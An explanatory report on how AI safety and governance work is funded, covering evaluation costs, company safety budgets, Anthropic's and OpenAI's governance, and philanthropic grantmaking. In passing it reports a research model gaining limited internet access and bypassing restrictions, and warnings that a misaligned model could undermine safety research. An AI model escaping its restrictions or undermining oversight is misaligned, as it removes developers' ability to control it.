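# Who funds AI safety and governance infrastructure, and how funding shapes its design

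## What has to be paid for, and how money can influence it

AI safety is the field of research and practice that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. AI governance is the set of laws, standards and institutions through which societies oversee the companies that build these systems. Both need money for staff, computing time and lasting institutions. That money comes from AI companies, philanthropists, governments and investors, and from compulsory fees under laws that legislatures have only begun to write. The source of the money affects more than the size of the field, because funders can often decide what the work examines and what happens to the results.

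A developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A funder is any person or body that gives, invests or appropriates money for safety or governance work. Many developers are also funders.

### Research, evaluations and institutions

Safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as intended and to notice when they don't. The experiments alone can cost as much as a researcher's salary. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) studies how to make tests of a model resemble real use. One model probes a second model, other models give feedback on the attempt, and the model under test then compares the result with transcripts from real deployments. The paper's results for one method, critique refinement, cost about $160,000 in model usage at list prices. This is a lower bound because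 it covers only the runs in the paper's figures and excludes the researchers' pay.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards work. The person or organisation that runs it, the evaluator, is independent if they can choose their methods and publish without the developer's approval. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), published on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, collects prices for tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to complete tasks in many steps. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once each through nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). One run is weak evidence, because on one benchmark a score of 60% can fall to 25% when the agent has to succeed consistently over eight runs.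 Running everything eight times would cost the leaderboard about $320,000. Researchers have found they can shrink older fixed-question tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking of models, but the best saving so far for agent tests is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

$320,000 is less than 1% of the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face gives as the training cost of a leading model, but it may be out of reach for a university group. *The Price of Progress* (2025) links the rising cost of benchmarking to the growth of private testing firms such as Artificial Analysis, which have the capital that academics lack.

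An audit is a wider check of a developer's claims, records and safety practices against a stated standard. Auditors review documents and logs and conduct interviews, so skilled labour probably costs more than computing. Several US states now want independent verification organisations (IVOs) to do this work. IVOs are outside bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria.

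Evaluators and auditors also depend on oversight tools that no single project would build for itself. These are the software, test sets, computing facilities and reporting systems that people use to evaluate or monitor AI. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository that stores evaluation results in a common format, so that other groups don't have to pay to run the same test again. The paper assumes that each evaluation uses 160,000 tokens of input and 32,000 of output (tokens are the word fragments that providers bill for). An evaluation of that size costs $0.96 on a mid-priced model and $1.60 on an expensive one, so some 230,000 evaluations would cost about $221,000 to $368,000. Maintaining the repository is a further cost.

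Standing institutions cost far more. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) gave it a budget of £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, with priority access to public computing power, and DSIT reports that it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is less firmly established. A House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding only in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

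### How the money arrives

Six routes carry the money:

- Company budgets cover a developer's own safety staff and the outside evaluators it hires. Where the developer both chooses and pays its evaluator, the arrangement is developer-pays (in credit rating, issuer-pays).
- Gifts come from foundations and individuals.
- Public appropriations are sums that a legislature or ministry assigns, as with UK AISI.
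- Investment buys equity, meaning ownership shares whose value rises and falls with the company. Some of the companies that take it are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit firms whose directors must balance shareholder returns with a stated public purpose.
- A levy or user fee is a compulsory payment by regulated firms that finances their regulator or inspector.
- In-kind support is help in the form of computing power, model access or software instead of cash.

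The fullest count for gifts is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform Manifund keeps up to date. It lists thirteen funders, including Manifund. Several of the 2026 figures for public and in-kind support come from HM Treasury's October announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Route | 2025 | 2026 | Kind of figure, and overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
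| Company budgets | No comparable total | No comparable total | Safety work shares staff and computing with other research |
| Gifts | About $570m | About $1.85bn expected | Sums of Manifund's figures, many of them best guesses; some money appears under two funders |
| Public appropriations (UK AISI only) | £66m | £60m planned, plus £120m announced in October | Official budgets by financial year; no period given for the £120m |
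| Investment | No comparable total | Hundreds of millions of dollars expected by the end of 2027 from one philanthropic investor | Forecast; includes biosecurity companies; same payer as the largest entry under gifts |
| Fees and levies | Mostly proposals | Mostly proposals | Illinois's compulsory audits start in 2028 |
| In-kind support | No comparable total | Up to £200m in model credits; $250m of computing power over five years | Face values, spread over several years; the credits go to a biosecurity laboratory |

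The apparent tripling of gifts should be treated with some caution, because most of the 2025 column records grants already made, while much of the 2026 column is a forecast. More than half of the 2026 total is also a single Coefficient Giving allocation to catastrophic risks in general, not just AI. Manifund thinks double counting between funders does not change the big picture much. That seems right for the total, but the total does not show how often the same few donors finance several funds.

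Some money belongs in more than one row. For example, UK AISI's Alignment Project, worth more than £27 million, has backing from charitable funders and from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The in-kind row is also less reliable than the others, because credits probably cost a developer less to supply than their face value.

### Why the market pays too little

Suppose a piece of safety research costs $1 million and would save each of ten developers $300,000. The work is worth doing because together they would save $3 million, but no developer would pay for it alone. If the results are public, each does best to wait for another to pay. The research also benefits people who buy nothing from any of the ten, which widens the gap between its total value and what any one developer would pay. Economists call published research like this a public good because one person's use of it leaves no less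 for others and nobody can easily exclude those who don't pay.

Much safety research is likely to be underfunded. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) stresses that the cost comes up front, before anyone knows whether the work will succeed, and that the findings also benefit others. The shortfall should therefore be worst for exploratory research and milder for small improvements to a developer's own product. Public grants are the usual remedy. Another is a pooled fund, which collects money from many payers and is spent by a body that none of them controls. According to the paper, an insurance mandate could create such a fund if the insurer were a joint or mutual one.

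Evaluations and safeguards face a related problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company which holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. But competition can also encourage spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a theoretical market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider, however, may spend too little because it cannot collect the full value its safety work creates for others. This result depends on the paper's assumptions, but it suggests that the companies that know most about the models are the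 ones that underspend on safety.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, asked when a society should control a risk by letting victims sue and when by setting safety rules in advance. The answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm in full, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Lawsuits have the advantage when the company knows far more than the regulator, because the company is better placed to choose its own precautions. But they deter less when the damage could exceed the company's assets or when nobody can trace the harm back to it. Advanced AI plausibly has all three features. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, modelled the same choice and found that neither tool alone brings the risk down to the right level and that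 using both is generally better.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that developers should pay for independent verification, since they create the risk, profit from it and may underinvest in understanding it. This goes beyond Shavell, who asked how to control risk, not who should pay the inspector. The extension is reasonable because an outside evaluation gives some of the developer's knowledge to people who can act on it. But if developers pay, evaluators depend on them for both money and information.

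### Five decisions a payer can make

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that taking part in an evaluation means little without control over its priorities, methods, publication and continuity. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers now largely dictate what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public sees. Together, the two accounts identify five decisions through which a payer can shape the work.

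1. What to study, and by what methods. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' institutes, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Others had set the harm categories, the scoring and the analysis.
2. Who does the work. A payer can pick people directly or write rules of eligibility. Mercor, a company that supplies data for training AI, opened a $5 million safety fund in September 2026 to institutions in the US and UK, but not to startups that sell training data themselves.
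3. What access they get. The African research community Masakhane built a safety benchmark called Uhura and ran it partly on free credits from OpenAI. The credits bought answers from the company's models and no view of their internal workings, so some kinds of test were impossible from the start.
4. What they may publish. A contract can give the payer a veto over findings. It can also do the reverse: the Foresight Institute, a research nonprofit, requires everyone it funds under its AI programme to release the work as open source.
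5. Whether the money continues. The team behind IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, pieced together computing from five short-term sources. An evaluator in that position may be unable to repeat a test when the next model comes out, and has a reason not to annoy anyone whose support is up for renewal.

A payer does not necessarily control all five. A foundation may choose only the topic and the grantee, and a developer can control access without giving any money.

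It is harder to establish how much these decisions matter in practice. Adan and colleagues examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa and found that African teams who designed an evaluation but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access behind it never got beyond partial independence. Only two of the twelve projects reached a high level of independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. They also coded philanthropic grants as resources that the evaluator controls and company credits as only partly so, which accounts for some of the advantage of grants. Their comparison of ten government institutes suggests that poverty does not explain everything, since Canada, like Kenya, had no documented part in running the models in any of the three joint exercises.

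### Conflict of interest and bias

A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. An evaluator whose next contract depends on the developer has one from the start. Showing that the judgement was biased takes separate evidence, such as evaluators paid by a developer passing models that others fail, or products with good marks going wrong more often than they should. Capture is a broader condition in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

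Kalkar and colleagues' affiliations include the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence, a public benefit corporation. Organisations of this kind could gain if laws directed money to independent evaluation. This is a reason to check their argument with some care, but it doesn't make it wrong.

Conflict-of-interest rules can be adopted before bias is proven. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation with forensic science, which had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not protect examiners from bias. They want evaluators who hold equity in a company not to assess that company. Some funders already act on the same reasoning. Coefficient Giving invests in AI and biosecurity companies as well as making grants, and by default it donates the shares to an unrelated malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants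 might affect.

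## Safety budgets inside AI companies and the claims of shareholders

At an AI company, the same managers make all five decisions through which a funder can shape safety work, and they also answer to shareholders for revenue. How far they can put safety first depends on how much that costs and who has the legal power to overrule them.

### How safety work competes with products

Safety work takes up a developer's staff, computing power and time. Researchers who could improve the next model study its failures instead. Chips running safety experiments can't train a new model or serve customers at the same time, so safety teams compete for them with teams whose work brings in revenue. And if testing reveals a problem just before a launch, fixing it delays a product that customers would otherwise be paying for.

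Some safety work pays for itself. Few businesses would hand their email or code to an agent that ignores instructions, so a developer has commercial reasons to train that behaviour out. The incentive is much weaker for tests that are useful mainly because they might reveal a reason not to launch.

Developers publish a good deal about the results of this work, mostly in reports that accompany new models, but very little about its cost. US accounting rules require a listed company to report its total research and development expense, but not the share that went to safety. There is also no agreed definition of safety spending. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests could count as safety or as product development, and a company that wanted to report a large safety budget could include it.

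In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

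The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If a company's total triples every year, 20% of the 2023 total is about 2% of the 2025 total. OpenAI published no usage figures that would let outsiders check whether it kept the promise.

### What a month's delay costs

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough comparison between a safety budget and a delayed release. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public, gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would raise monthly revenue by 20%, and a month's delay loses only that month's increase and drives no customers away for good, the delay costs about $1.1 billion in revenue.

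To estimate the safety budget, suppose that 10% of staff work on safety at a full cost of $1 million each. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so safety staff would cost $530 million. Suppose also that safety teams get computing power worth 1% of the company's running costs. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies running costs of about $60 billion a year, so the computing power adds $600 million. The total is again about $1.1 billion.

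| Assumed revenue gain from the new model | Revenue lost in a one-month delay | Safety work the same sum would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.28bn | About 3 months |
| 20% | $1.12bn | About 12 months |
| 40% | $2.24bn | About 24 months |

Apart from the revenue, margin and headcount, these inputs are guesses, and the match in the middle row is a coincidence. Lost revenue overstates lost profit, because serving a new model costs money. But it could understate the damage if a rival launches in the meantime and keeps the customers. Still, the comparison suggests that the size of a safety budget is a poor guide to whether a company would delay. A company this large can easily afford 500 safety researchers, but acting on what they find is expensive.

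A share listing adds another cost. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price reduces the company's market value by $15 billion, about thirteen times the assumed annual safety budget.

### What directors owe, and who can sue

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company, such as Google DeepMind's parent Alphabet, owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. They still have a lot of room to spend on safety because, under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal stake. A board could therefore justify a delay by arguing that a disaster would hurt the company in the long run.

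Directors have less discretion when they openly put something else ahead of shareholder value. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, because its directors had adopted it to protect a community-minded culture rather than the value of the shares. Directors who sell control of a company for cash must also seek the best price. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, where the size of Elon Musk's 2022 offer would have obliged the directors to sell even if they had thought him the wrong owner.

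OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors must consider more than shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic states in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance those interests with the best interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

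The Delaware statute sets no weights for this balance, so a board could comply whether it usually favoured safety or profit. A court will accept the directors' choice if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and chose something a person of sound judgment could have approved. Directors owe the public no duty under these provisions, so anyone the company harms can't sue to enforce the balance, though other laws may give them a claim.

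Only shareholders can bring that suit. In a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, 2% would have cost about $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, and about 24,100 shares would have met it. A small group of safety-minded investors could therefore sue, though winning would be much harder. Investors who think the board has given up too much profit can also sue this way.

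A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose, but its board chooses the standards. Experts told Ortutay that this leaves Anthropic wide leeway. The other listed PBCs, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, so they offer little precedent.

### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to the closing figures from Anthropic (2026), the public offering raised $93.5 billion at $83 a share. The company received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold received the rest. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately, for a total of $119.5 billion. NPR's figure of $81.3 billion for the public offering leaves out 147 million extra shares that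 the banks running the sale had an option to buy.

The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts the value at about $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

The new shareholders got little direct control. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the business partners' shares carry almost no voting rights. The founders wanted the extra votes partly as protection from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

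Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold one share that exists to give them a say over the board. According to Ortutay, the trustees elect three of the seven directors outright, and the other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. NPR's less detailed account counts this seat among four that the trust appoints.

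This looks like a loss for the trust. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described an arrangement in which the trust elected four directors with no such condition, although one seat was vacant. Trustees who want to stop a release now need the seventh director's support. They also have no authority over daily decisions, so their main remedy is to replace directors, which may be too slow when a launch is weeks away.

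NPR reports that the seven co-founders can also abolish the trust if they all agree and have a majority of the shareholder votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for more tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their powers. Mowshowitz reads the filing the same way, but expects the trust to gain control once enough founders have left.

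The people who could overrule the trust also have the most to lose if the share price falls. When NPR reported on the listing, each co-founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion, and employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive to protect the share price, but they still have a reason to want it high because they would have more to give.

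Creditors and suppliers also have claims on the company. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the filing, more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts all computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The law professor Ann Lipton thinks the need for money is the real constraint on whatever the founders and the trust might want to do for society (The Verge, quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*). This seems right, because the company would still have to raise money for data centres even if special voting shares stopped investors from removing its board.

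### The foundation that controls OpenAI

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI through its power to appoint and remove the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. This arrangement dates from a restructuring in October 2025, when the foundation held about 26% of the shares. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, allowed the restructuring on conditions that go well beyond ordinary PBC law. On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, and a committee of the foundation can halt a release.

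On paper, this is a stronger safeguard than Anthropic's because it removes the balancing of interests when safety and profit conflict. But the two boards had nearly the same members when the arrangement began, and the foundation's wealth, which also funds its grants, is largely OpenAI shares.

OpenAI's history is a reason for caution about formal powers of this kind. Its nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors responsible for the firing left. The board had the legal authority to fire him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff and investors.

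### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business. Anthropic says that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend) could undermine that work. It also says that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Money spent on safety may therefore buy less protection than it appears to, and much of the cost of a disaster would fall on the public.

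Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest example of a company losing revenue over a principle. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic tells investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere. The company was willing to lose sales over how customers use a model, which is not quite the same as holding back a model that might be unsafe.

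Anthropic is more guarded on that second question in its filing. Mowshowitz concludes that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, it will accept embedded evaluators (outside testers who work inside the company) but won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to get AI systems to build their successors, the kind of work that many critics most want it to slow down. Yet on the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that systems are safe, and not to bend to business pressure.

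The tone of a prospectus is weak evidence of a company's intent, because companies can be liable for misleading investors and their lawyers cut promises that might not hold. The warnings may even help a cautious board, since shareholders who bought after reading that safety could cost them money will find it harder to complain when it does.

### Does commercial success pay for safety?

Amodei argues for building a large business because a developer at the frontier can show rivals how to work responsibly and raise standards across the industry, a "race to the top". Commercial success also pays for the chips and staff that safety research needs. Critics reply that the business now takes priority over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Three former employees and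 two other people familiar with the company said Anthropic had struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew past 5,000 staff.

The funding argument is true but weak. The $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised in November would cover the safety budget assumed above for about a century, and a company that wanted only to pay for safety research would need a tiny fraction of that. The better argument is that researchers can't study the most capable models unless somebody builds them. Whether that justifies building them depends on whether the company will stop when researchers find something bad.

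*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a public exchange between Amodei and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed occasions when Anthropic accepted a commercial cost, including delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biology questions aggressively and supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law. Calvin pointed to a new version of Anthropic's safety framework that dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that the items on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act. Calvin's example seems more important here, because a binding promise to stop matters most when stopping would cost the company most.

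OpenAI's record has changed more sharply. In 2024 Washington Post reporters found that it had compressed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. In 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that testers who once had months with a new model were getting days. OpenAI attributed the shorter testing time partly to automation.

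OpenAI accepted delays in 2026 for safety reasons. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that the company was halting some training for two weeks. OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

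These decisions are stronger evidence than any published budget because they involved a sacrifice the size of the one in the worked example, a lost product cycle of about a month. They don't prove that the foundation's control was the reason for them. A model had just bypassed its restrictions, and continuing might have exposed the company to lawsuits and regulation. OpenAI also had no public share price to protect, and Altman said in September that it had postponed its own listing.

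Anthropic moved the other way in the weeks before it published its filing. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users' cybersecurity sessions about 60% less often, while OpenAI was warning customers to expect more interruptions. The change may simply reflect better filters, since blocking a legitimate medical question makes nobody safer. Outsiders can't tell whether the filters are better or just looser without knowing how many dangerous requests now get through, which the interruption figures don't show.

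## How philanthropic grants are raised and allocated

A foundation can pay for research that no developer would buy. It loses no sales when a safety test delays a model, and its managers answer to donors instead of customers or shareholders. But a few donors supply most of the money, so how they choose among projects strongly affects what gets built.

### Who gives, and how much

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The figures below come from Manifund.

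| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Money and focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mostly Tuna and Moskovitz; technical safety, security, policy, training |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined by Moskovitz in 2026; mostly extinction risk from AI |
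| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss nonprofit; misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Several donors; urgent gaps, with about one full-time employee |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric and Wendy Schmidt; university research |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donors on its platform; open to any project |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | More than a dozen donors; safety and governance in Europe and Asia |

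These organisations raise money in different ways. Coefficient started with one couple's fortune and now recruits other donors who give more than $250,000 a year. Longview designs giving strategies for people who can give at least $1 million a year, and moves most of its money by recommending grants for them to make. Astralis runs a pooled fund in which no donor dominates, and it refuses money from major AI companies, their employees, governments and political parties active in AI policy. SFF makes some of its grants as matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors also give. In 2025 these pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

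The funders with a 2025 figure in Manifund's digest gave a total of $566 million, of which Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72%. The $409 million combines Coefficient's main AI fund with a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations). Using that figure instead would lower Coefficient's share to 69%. Adding the roughly $30 million that Astralis gave in its first 18 months to the original total would lower the share by about as much.

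Double counting makes Coefficient's share look smaller than it is, because money it gives to another grantmaker is counted again under that grantmaker's name. Funders also leave some grants unpublished, so "around 70%" is about as precise as the figures allow.

Under Manifund's forecasts, Coefficient's share falls to about 54% in 2026, even though its giving more than doubles, because other funders are also giving more and the OpenAI Foundation has started making grants. The $1 billion forecast for Coefficient also covers other catastrophic risks, but Coefficient's own September figures show more than $1 billion for AI work alone and a separate amount of more than $150 million for biosecurity.

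### Staff who go looking for projects

Coefficient has 43 people on AI-focused grant teams, and they find most projects through their own research. In one version of this, which *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* calls "active grantmaking", a grantmaker decides what the field lacks, writes a proposal for an organisation that would supply it, and pitches the idea to possible founders.

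Staff also write calls for proposals, which set the agenda less directly. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) listed about twenty topics in technical safety, such as testing whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. One topic, "new moonshots", was open to ideas not on the list. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) is a narrower $10 million call, run with Macroscopic. It opens with a long argument that countries such as the UK, Japan and Canada can make AI development safer, then invites projects that would help them do so.

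Once a Coefficient Giving grantmaker has investigated a project, a typical grant needs active approval from only one other person. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to its AI portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that works on mathematical and other rigorous approaches to alignment. That is slightly more than all the other funders in Manifund's figures gave in 2025. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported that Resolution had existed only since June when it announced the grant in July. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million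 that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The process took six weeks. Coefficient is the sole funder for now, though Resolution wants a mixture of sources later.

Coefficient can withhold a third of the money if Resolution can't recruit, which makes the grant less risky than its total size suggests. The condition also gives Coefficient influence after the grant begins.

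Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders, supported by talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. Coefficient argues that AI needs institutions like aviation's certification authorities and accident investigators. Funding ranges from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to grow.

Staff-led search tends to produce large grants, because even small ones take time to investigate. Coefficient says staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more. If 43 people have to grant $1 billion a year, each has to grant about $23 million. In $50,000 grants, that would be about 465 per person, more than one a day. The average grant listed by Coefficient's main AI fund rose from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in the part of 2026 published so far, and the list doesn't include Resolution.

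### Evaluators who each control part of the budget

SFF relies on outside evaluators, whom it calls Recommenders, and a piece of software. The method is the "S-process", short for simulation process. From the descriptions by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it works roughly as follows:

1. Each evaluator states how much another dollar would be worth to each applicant, at every level of funding. The value normally falls as the applicant gets more.
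2. The funder does the same for the evaluators, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.
3. The software simulates where the money would go. The evaluators discuss the results, voting on which topics to take up, and revise their numbers.
4. After the last meeting the software produces the allocation, and the funder can make final adjustments.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who has been an evaluator in four rounds, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that during allocation, everyone takes turns giving to the best opportunity left on their own list.

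Suppose a funder has $600,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ada and Ben, with $300,000 each. Three applicants could each use up to $300,000. The numbers show how much Ada and Ben think each successive $100,000 to an applicant is worth, regardless of who gives it.

| Applicant | Ada: first, second, third $100,000 | Ben: first, second, third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory lab | 10, 7, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
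| Policy group | 6, 3, 1 | 9, 6, 3 |
| Training course | 2, 1, 0 | 7, 5, 4 |

Ada first gives $100,000 to the theory lab, which she values at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to the policy group, which he values at 9. Ada then gives the theory lab a second $100,000, which is worth 7 to her, while a second $100,000 for the policy group is worth only 3. Ben gives $100,000 to the training course because he values that at 7 and more money for the policy group at 6. Ada gives the theory lab its final $100,000, and Ben gives the last $100,000 to the policy group. The theory lab ends with $300,000, the policy group with $200,000 and the training course with $100,000.

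The theory lab gets everything it could use, although Ben thinks it is worthless. A committee that needed both votes would have given it nothing. If the funder had averaged the two sets of numbers and spent the money in order of value, each applicant would have received $200,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process deliberately favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

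But evaluators can gain by lying. If Ben pretends that the policy group is worthless, Ada eventually gives it $100,000 herself, and Ben can spend all $300,000 on the training course. The total value rises from 22 to 25 by Ben's true values and falls from 32 to 26 by Ada's. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. That seems plausible when a dozen people discuss their numbers with each other, but less so if the process grows to include strangers.

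SFF's 2025 round had a Main Track with six evaluators and Freedom and Fairness tracks with three each. Of the $1.61 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $1.56 million came from the Freedom evaluators and only $46,000 from the Main evaluators. SFF also includes an averaged evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which can account for much of a grant. The Main evaluators recommended nothing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, but $431,000 of its $756,000 came from the average. It seems that many evaluators liked the organisation but few put it at the top of their lists.

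### The 2026 round

In 2026, more than 200 applications passed SFF's initial filter, and SFF expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on the round, which is less than nine minutes per application even with no meetings. Evaluators only had to skim each application, but Mowshowitz spent well over 30 hours, still felt short of time, and describes the process as "under a lot of strain".

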